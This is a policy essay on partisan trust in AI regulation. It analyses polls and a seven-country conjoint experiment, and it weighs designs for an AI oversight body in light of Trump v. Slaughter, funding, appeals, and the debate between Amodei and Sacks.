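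There are hints in the polling that people worry more about AI when the other party governs it. In Pew's longer series, about 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life in 2023, under President Biden. By June 2025, under Trump, the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. Navigator asked a similar question in October 2026 and found 34 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats more anxious than hopeful. The different wording makes the levels hard to compare, but the order of the parties has reversed since 2023.

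The rise in Democrats' concern from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 doesn't fit the idea, because a Democrat was president at the time. ChatGPT appeared in that period and evidently worried people whoever was in office. The series also measures worry about AI, not distrust of the regulator, so it supports the idea only weakly.

Republicans' opinions of Trump's AI policy count against the simplest version of the idea, in which partisans just trust their own president. In *Trump and AI*, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI policy and 42 per cent weren't sure. While 73 per cent put safety first, only 28 per cent believed that he did. Reuters and Ipsos found that a third of Republicans thought his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Among Democrats, approval was 4 per cent for both his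 job performance and his AI policy, so they may have been judging the president in both answers.

People may automatically distrust a president from the other party without automatically trusting one from their own. That would hurt a regulator under the president's direct control, which would face the opposition's hostility from the start and still have to earn the support of the president's party. But these are two questions from one poll, and the large share of undecided Republicans could still move towards the president's position once they learn what it is.

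### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between packages, whereas ordinary polls let them approve of everything. The features of each package vary at random, so the researchers can work out how much each feature matters. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

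Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three on the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Each set of three came after a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- its authors were either government authorities or technology firms
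- it applied at either the national or the international level

Participants picked the proposal they preferred from each pair, then rated both from 1 to 7. The main statistic is the marginal mean, the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose:

$$\text{MM}_l = E[Y \mid X_k = l]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the participant chose the proposal and 0 if not, and $X_k = l$ means that feature $k$ has the value $l$ (for example, the purpose is safety). Participants chose exactly one proposal from each pair, so they chose 50 per cent of all proposals. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, so they chose about 56 per cent of the safety proposals and 44 per cent of the innovation ones.

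This understates how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, and the choice between them could reveal nothing about safety. If $x$ is the share choosing safety when the two purposes differed, then

$$0.57x + 0.43 \times 0.50 = 0.56$$

which gives an $x$ of about 61 per cent. So roughly three people in five chose safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation. This is a clear preference, but far from the 76 to 12 per cent in *Trump and AI*. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, so the difference between countries can't explain much of this. People who can simply name a priority seem to sound more united than people who must weigh it against who writes the rules and where they apply.

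The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. On average, people preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Participants in every country leaned toward safety, though in China the preference wasn't statistically significant.

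Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's ideology was unrelated to how strongly they agreed that AI required regulation, and did not affect which kind of proposal they preferred. Perceptions of AI mattered more. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, had a stronger preference for safety.

Their supplement qualifies this slightly. The question of who should make the rules was the only one on which they expected ideology to matter. Before collecting the data, they predicted that people on the left would favour government over technology firms more strongly than people on the right would. They found only modest differences, which they counted as limited support for the prediction. In an exploratory comparison, people with more confidence in their national government were also more willing to have it regulate AI. If that confidence rises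 and falls with the party in power, support for a public regulator might too.

The finding of no ideological divide is also limited by how the researchers measured ideology. They averaged three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. An American who wants the state to do more for workers counts as left-wing on that scale even if he votes for Trump. The comparison between left and right also pools seven countries, and only about a seventh of the sample was American, so it could miss a sharp division between Democrats and Republicans.

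Data quality is less of a worry. About 39 per cent of participants failed a deliberately difficult attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the pattern rather than creating it.

### What a party's name could change

The phrase "government authorities" doesn't name a president. A Democrat who chose government over technology firms may have pictured career scientists, and a Republican who gave the same answer may have pictured the Trump administration. In a real dispute, people learn who is behind a rule about as soon as they learn what it is.

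Political scientists have long doubted that most citizens hold consistently left-wing or right-wing opinions. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) review this research in *Conditional Values* and report that opinions become more coherent when people link an issue to particular groups, to competition between parties or to steady signals from political leaders. They argue that opinions of AI may not yet be tied to one ideology. Their own data fit this argument. They sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into eleven groups by general values, and the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent. Most of the disagreement was within groups. However, they studied opinions of AI itself, not of rules for it.

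On this account, Lundgren and Tallberg measured opinion before political leaders tell people which side they are on. American voters are still getting mixed signals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right ally of Trump, have both called for federal action on AI, while Trump has resisted slowing AI down. An experiment without party names may well measure current opinion accurately but predict poorly what people will think after the parties have fought over a bill for a year.

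A total can also conceal the change when it comes. The AI Policy Institute's review process had the support of 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans. Imagine that pollsters describe the same process as "President Trump's review", and that support becomes 56 per cent among Democrats and 84 per cent among Republicans. These figures are invented. With equal numbers from each party, overall support would be 70 per cent under both descriptions, and a newspaper could print the same headline twice. But the difference between the parties would have moved by 40 points:

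$$(56 - 84) - (76 - 64) = -40$$

Neither the AI Policy Institute's question nor Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals attached a name to a rule, so they don't measure how much opinion would shift if one were attached. In the nearest result, from DiGiuseppe and Robison, a warning of partisan bias reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness by about a quarter. People may react differently to a law than to a chatbot, and a president's name may be a stronger signal than a warning about training data.

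Pollsters could test whether a politician's name changes the partisan gap by showing a random half of respondents the rule alone and the other half the rule with the name. They would need to repeat the test with a politician from each party, since the same name may lower support in one party and raise it in the other. A normal poll of 1,000 voters, if 800 of them support a party, would have about 200 people in each combination of party and wording. That is only enough to reliably detect a shift of about 20 points in the partisan gap. Detecting a 10-point shift would require nearly 800 people in each combination, or more than 3,000 partisans for every name tested.

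### How to judge a poll that claims bipartisan support

A reader can check such a claim in a few minutes if the pollster has published the questions and the results by party.

1. Read the exact question and decide whether it asks about having rules, about a particular rule or about an enforcer. Don't use an answer to one as evidence about another.
2. Find out who paid for the poll, when it took place and whether the respondents were adults, registered voters or likely voters. A sponsor with a cause can still run a fair poll, but it also chose which questions to ask.
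3. Look at each party separately. "Bipartisan" should mean a majority in both, and the margin of error for a party that makes up a third of the sample is about 1.7 times the published one.
4. Check what respondents could say and what they had to give up. Trump's disapproval rating on AI was 67 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone took a side, and 52 per cent in *Trump and AI*, where 29 per cent weren't sure.
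5. See whether the question named the people who would enforce the rule. Words like "independent", "bipartisan" and "formal" don't count as names.
6. Look for the same question under a president of the other party, or with a politician's name attached at random.

The AI Policy Institute's poll does well on the first three steps, with a specific rule, a known sponsor and a majority in each party. But it didn't specify a cost or a reviewer. It is therefore good evidence that voters in both parties like the idea of reviewing advanced models before release, but hardly any evidence that Democrats would accept a review by the present administration, or that Republicans would accept one by the next Democratic administration.

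## Designing an oversight body that both parties can trust

Majorities in both parties like the idea of reviewing advanced models before release, but pollsters didn't tell them who would do the reviewing. Anyone setting up a review body has to decide who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who pays for it, how much it covers, what it publishes, who hears appeals and whether it speaks on other political matters. Older institutions have tried most of the options, and several lost one party's trust.

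### Who appoints the leaders

Justices of the United States Supreme Court have about as much job security as a government can offer, since they serve for life and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Even so, the Court hasn't kept the approval of both parties. In July 2015, just after it ruled for same-sex marriage, Gallup found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans approved of its work. In July 2025, when three Trump appointees were part of a six-to-three conservative majority, the figures were 11 and 75 per cent. Job security lets judges rule against the president who chose them, but the public still notices who that was. Low approval doesn't necessarily mean a lack of legitimacy, though, since many people who dislike the Court's rulings still accept them.

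Another approach is to give each party half the seats. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and it needs four votes to open an investigation. When all the seats are filled and split evenly, neither party can use the commission against the other. But if the members divide three to three, the complaint normally goes no further, so a tie favours the accused. This applies bridging to an agency and has the same drawback, which is that it often produces no decision. In spring 2025 the commission lost the ability to vote on cases after Trump dismissed a Democratic member and two Republicans left, leaving three members, too few for a quorum.

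In 2007 Wisconsin's legislature voted almost unanimously to create the Government Accountability Board, in which former judges with no party role supervised elections and ethics. The board later took part in an investigation of the Republican governor's campaign and its allies. Republican legislators abolished it in 2015 and replaced it with two commissions split evenly between the parties. The board's defenders thought Republicans were punishing it for doing its job, while many Republicans thought the investigation showed that it had never been neutral. Agreement between the parties when a body is founded is evidently weak evidence that both will still want it after its first big case.

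### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For most of the past century, Congress could bar the president from firing commissioners without a good reason. The leading example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, no more than three of its five members could belong to one party (Smith, 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*), and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

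On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The president no longer has to give a cause for firing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) explains. The majority began with the constitution, which gives the executive power to the president. A democratic argument also supports the ruling, since voters can hardly punish a president for the actions of an agency he can't control.

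The dissenting justices replied that the old rule was settled, and that presidents could now remove the heads of many other agencies at will. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists several of these agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is probably the closest American model for a body that licenses a dangerous technology. In 2025, when the Court temporarily let Slaughter's dismissal stand, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

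The one clear exception is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, while her lawsuit continued. Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) attributes the exception to a long tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls the ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook answer the accusations against her.

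Congress still has several options, none of them as simple as a protected commission:

- **A mixed commission without job protection.** *Slaughter* concerned dismissals, so Congress can probably still reserve seats for each party. But the president could fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty, as he did at the FTC.
- **A board that only tests and reports.** The ruling covers executive power, and a board that gives no orders may not have any. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices lack such power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve. Congress would be taking a legal risk.
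- **Testers inside Congress.** The Congressional Budget Office already works this way on the cost of laws. Under a 1986 ruling, *Bowsher v. Synar*, an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law, so these testers could publish a finding but not block a model.
- **A specialised court.** DLA Piper notes that the justices left open whether Congress may protect judges on courts such as the Court of Federal Claims, which lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges. A court of this kind could hear appeals about AI models.
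- **State bodies.** The ruling interprets the president's powers, not those of governors, so a state could still create a protected commission if its own constitution allows one.

A federal AI overseer outside the courts can probably have either leaders whom the president can't dismiss or the power to block a model, but not both.

### Who pays

A company that pays for its own oversight may be able to end it alone, as Meta did with its American fact-checking programme. From 2016 Meta paid outside organisations to check Facebook posts, and required them to belong to a network that certified them as nonpartisan. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and announced the end of the programme in the United States. The fact-checkers replied that they had never removed a post, because Meta decided what to do with their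 verdicts. Meta could end the programme whether or not the fact-checkers were biased. Its announcement came less than two weeks before the inauguration of Donald Trump, who had long complained of censorship.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about individual posts, was better protected because the company had put the board's funding into a trust. In April 2025 the board criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, but it couldn't reverse them because Meta had promised to follow its decisions only on particular posts.

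An oversight body that depends on a yearly vote in Congress for its funding can lose its staff after one unpopular decision. The Federal Reserve avoids this by paying its costs from its own earnings. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from company fees. The fees help it review medicines faster, though critics say it has become too eager to approve them. Credit rating agencies are a worse precedent for industry funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and many securities with top grades failed.

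For AI, the best compromise may be a levy, set by law, that all large developers pay into a common fund. No developer could choose its examiner or cut off the money after a bad result. Congress could still repeal the levy, but that would take a public vote and usually the president's signature.

### How narrow the remit should be

The Federal Reserve's main tasks are stable prices and high employment, and even with so narrow a job it has still drawn blame. Gallup's measure of confidence in Jerome Powell, then its chair, fell from 58 per cent in 2020 to 36 per cent in 2023, after the worst inflation in forty years. Under President Biden, Democrats had more confidence in Powell than Republicans did, although Trump had first appointed him. A narrow task doesn't remove partisanship, but Powell's critics could point to the inflation rate, which he was supposed to keep down.

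The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a much broader role in the covid pandemic, with advice that affected schools, churches and workplaces. Republicans came to trust it far less than Democrats did. KFF, a health research organisation, found that Democrats' trust in the CDC for information on vaccines fell by more than 20 percentage points between September 2023 and September 2025. By then control of the government had changed, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, was running the health department. Republicans' trust didn't rise enough to make up for the loss. An agency that one party already distrusts can evidently lose the other party's trust too when new leaders take over.

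Governments have already narrowed the work of two AI testing bodies. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that national security had been used to justify censorship.

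A body that checks for dangerous abilities will find it easier to keep both parties' trust if somebody else tests for political slant. Testers from both parties might agree on whether a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, but not on whether it is "woke." Narrowing the body's work in this way can also look partisan, however. When an institute announces that it will stop studying bias, Democrats who associate the word with race may see this as a concession to Republicans. Congress could reduce this problem by assigning discrimination and political slant to other named agencies.

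### What to publish and who hears appeals

In the fact-checking experiments, adding an explanation narrowed the partisan gap more than changing the checker did. However, the Supreme Court explains its decisions at length, and the parties' approval of it still moved in opposite directions. Explanations probably help most with people who haven't already decided what the verdict should be.

An AI overseer also can't publish everything. For example, a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous. The overseer could publish the threshold before the test, then the score, the number of attempts and the names of the people who signed the finding. A few members of Congress from each party, with security clearance, could read the rest. Publishing the threshold in advance would partly answer suppliers' complaint about the government's undisclosed benchmarks for bias, because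 developers would know what counted as failing.

Ordinary federal courts are the natural place for appeals, but using them doesn't end the argument about partisanship, because news reports of cases like the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic usually mention which president appointed each judge. Assigning judges at random helps, since neither side can then choose a friendly court. Appeals also need to be fast, because a ruling that takes two years comes too late to help the developer, even if it wins.

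The right to appeal should also cover both decisions to block a model and decisions to clear one. If only developers can appeal, courts will correct wrongful blocks but not wrongful clearances, so the system will drift towards releasing models. A state attorney general or the minority party's leaders in Congress could have the right to challenge a clearance.

### Speaking on other political matters

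In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected the journal's reputation. In 2021 he randomly assigned 4,260 Americans to read about the endorsement or about something unrelated to politics. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. They were also less likely to ask for its articles on how well vaccines worked, and trusted scientists in general less.

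The endorsement brought little benefit to offset these losses. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, if at all, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. *Nature*'s editors replied in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when they thought it necessary. A journal can reasonably decide that staying silent about a candidate who threatens science is worse than losing readers. An overseer has less freedom because it needs obedience even from people who would never have chosen to consult it.

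Zhang studied a single endorsement by a magazine, not a regulator, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Even so, an AI overseer's leaders should take the easy precaution of saying nothing about elections, wars or court appointments while in office, and should disclose their past donations before anyone else finds them. Similar advice could help AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with the industry's leaders by October. A proposal for an overseer may lose support simply because one of those leaders made it.

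### The bodies that exist and the ones on offer

Five kinds of overseer already have a staff, a pilot or a detailed proposal, and Congress could add an independent commission.

| Form | Who controls it | Where it stands | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The Commerce Department, under the president | Tests models by agreement with developers | No |
| Independent commission | Its members, though the president could dismiss them | An idea without a law | Only if Congress allows it |
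| Licensed private auditors | The agency that issues the licences | A proposal, with voluntary audits so far | Only if an agency acts on the findings |
| Evaluators placed inside companies | The company, by contract | At work in Anthropic | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The British government | Tests models by agreement with developers | No |
| The EU's AI Office | The European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Yes, within the EU |

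American federal oversight is still voluntary. On 2 June 2026, the Star-Telegram reports, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit models for a security review, but they may decline. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

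CAISI has the technical staff and the government's confidence. But its renaming showed how easily a new administration can redirect it, so the party out of power has little reason to trust it.

Private auditors can look less partisan. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and let companies choose among them. Competition might make the auditors more efficient, but it could also make them lenient, as it did with credit rating agencies. If the licensing agency assigned auditors at random, developers couldn't pick a lenient one, but the agency could still favour one party when granting licences.

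Evaluators inside a company see far more than outsiders do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example and cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can report it, but no law makes the company stop.

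Britain's AI Security Institute is further from American party politics, and its testers have experience with the most advanced models. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and it answers to a government that Americans can't vote out. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers: under the AI Act it can demand information and test general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or order a model off the European market. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. But Republicans trust the EU on AI much less than Democrats do, so an American overseer that relied on the AI Office's verdicts would start with a partisan gap in trust. The overseer might do better to run its own tests and check them against European and British results.

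### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a much stronger American system. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives five principles for legislation. The investor and writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, not just before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
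2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test frontier models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and check that safety practices match what the companies have described.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
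5. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles, on testing and capability levels, come close to requiring a licence to train a model. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with both passages.

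David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry, or its largest firms, gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. VandeHei and Allen quote his main argument, that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

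Sacks also objects to the cutoff for which models the rules would cover. A bill that he attributes to Anthropic would apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The largest models use roughly $10^{27}$, so he considers the cutoff about 100 times too low, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number will cover more and more small companies. This is a fair criticism of the number, but Congress could instead tie the cutoff to a fraction of the largest training runs or to a developer's total spending. A higher cutoff would, however, exempt smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models.

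The motive behind the plan is harder to judge. Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September Sacks described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the big companies. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd request if the company only wants an advantage. The charge could still be true, though, because a rule can hurt a large company and hurt its small rivals more. Kahn (2026) responds in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* that licensing doesn't have to lead to regulatory capture, and that many industries do well under safety rules.

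Fear of capture exists on the left as well as the right. In the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Keeping an overseer visibly independent of the large developers would therefore address a complaint from both parties, which few other design choices can do.

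Sacks came closest to stating his conditions in October, when he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). To accept an overseer, people who share his view would probably need an exemption for small developers that can't shrink over time, costs that rise with a company's size, and tests that no developer wrote. Amodei would need rules that bind every frontier company. He writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Critics such as Karpf would need real penalties and examiners whom the companies don't choose or pay.

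These demands are mostly compatible. A law could exempt small developers, fund the examiners through a levy and punish large companies that break the rules. The main disagreement is over whether the government should be able to stop a training run at all. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was the developers' responsibility and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Changing who sits on the commission won't persuade someone who thinks the government doesn't need this power.

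Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it will need Trump's signature. If the bill creates a power to block models, the first administration to hold that power would be one that has already tried to punish Anthropic, so Democrats have as much reason as Sacks to want it narrow.

### A blocked model under two designs

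Suppose a Republican is president, and one of his largest donors owns a company that has just finished a powerful new model. Testers find that it gives a novice usable help in making a dangerous virus. What happens next depends on how the oversight body is designed.

In the **single agency**, a director whom the president appoints, and can dismiss, runs the tests, makes the decision and publishes a short statement.

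In the **divided system**, Congress employs six testers, three chosen by each party's leaders. They apply a threshold published in advance, and a finding requires four of their signatures. An official under the president must then block the model within two weeks or publish reasons for refusing. Judges drawn by lot hear appeals against either decision. This design fits *Slaughter* because the testers give no orders and the official who can block the model answers to the president.

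Suppose that the single agency's director blocks the model. Democrats will find this unusually convincing, because a president's appointee has acted against the president's friend. They would find a clearance much less convincing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference clear. If Democrats start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, then after a block they should think the chance is

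$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{0.2\,d}{0.2\,d + 0.8\,s}$$

where $d$ is the chance, in their view, that the overseer would block a dangerous model and $s$ the chance that it would block a safe one. Say they expect the single agency to block 30 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones when the maker is a friend of the president, but 80 and 30 per cent when the maker is linked to the Democrats. They expect the divided system to block 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, whoever made them. All these figures are invented.

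| Verdict | Democrats' belief that the model is dangerous: single agency | Divided system |
|---|---|---|
| President's friend blocked | 88% | 80% |
| President's friend cleared | 15% | 5% |
| Democrats' friend blocked | 40% | 80% |
| Democrats' friend cleared | 7% | 5% |

The single agency's block against the president's friend is the most believable verdict in the table, but Democrats would expect such a block only about 7 per cent of the time. If the same agency blocked a company linked to their own party, they would think the model was probably safe. An overseer can't earn general trust from one brave decision if people expect such decisions to be rare.

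Republicans would see the single agency differently. Many would consider it accountable because voters chose the president who appointed its director. They might be puzzled if the director blocked a model from the president's donor, but the president could fire the director for disloyalty and appoint someone who would clear it. Republicans who trust the president could then regard the block as a mistake he had corrected, while Democrats would take the firing as proof that the agency had never been independent. If a Democrat won the next presidential election, the two parties would switch views.

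In the divided system, the finding needs the signature of at least one tester chosen by Republican leaders. That gives Republican voters a reason to take it seriously, although the donor will call that tester a traitor. Under *Slaughter*, the president can still tell his official not to block the model. But the official has to publish reasons for rejecting a finding signed by people chosen by both parties, so voters can see how the president used his power, and a court can examine the reasons.

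The divided system works less well if the testers split three to three. Three loyal testers can protect the donor if a tie means release, and three hostile ones can stop any company they dislike if a tie means a block. The law could instead send ties to an outside laboratory drawn by lot from a list both parties had approved. The laboratory would repeat the test against the same threshold while the model stayed unreleased for, say, 30 days. If it couldn't finish in time, the company could release the model. That deadline would sometimes let a dangerous model through, and people who fear a catastrophe more than a partisan overseer may well think the risk too high.
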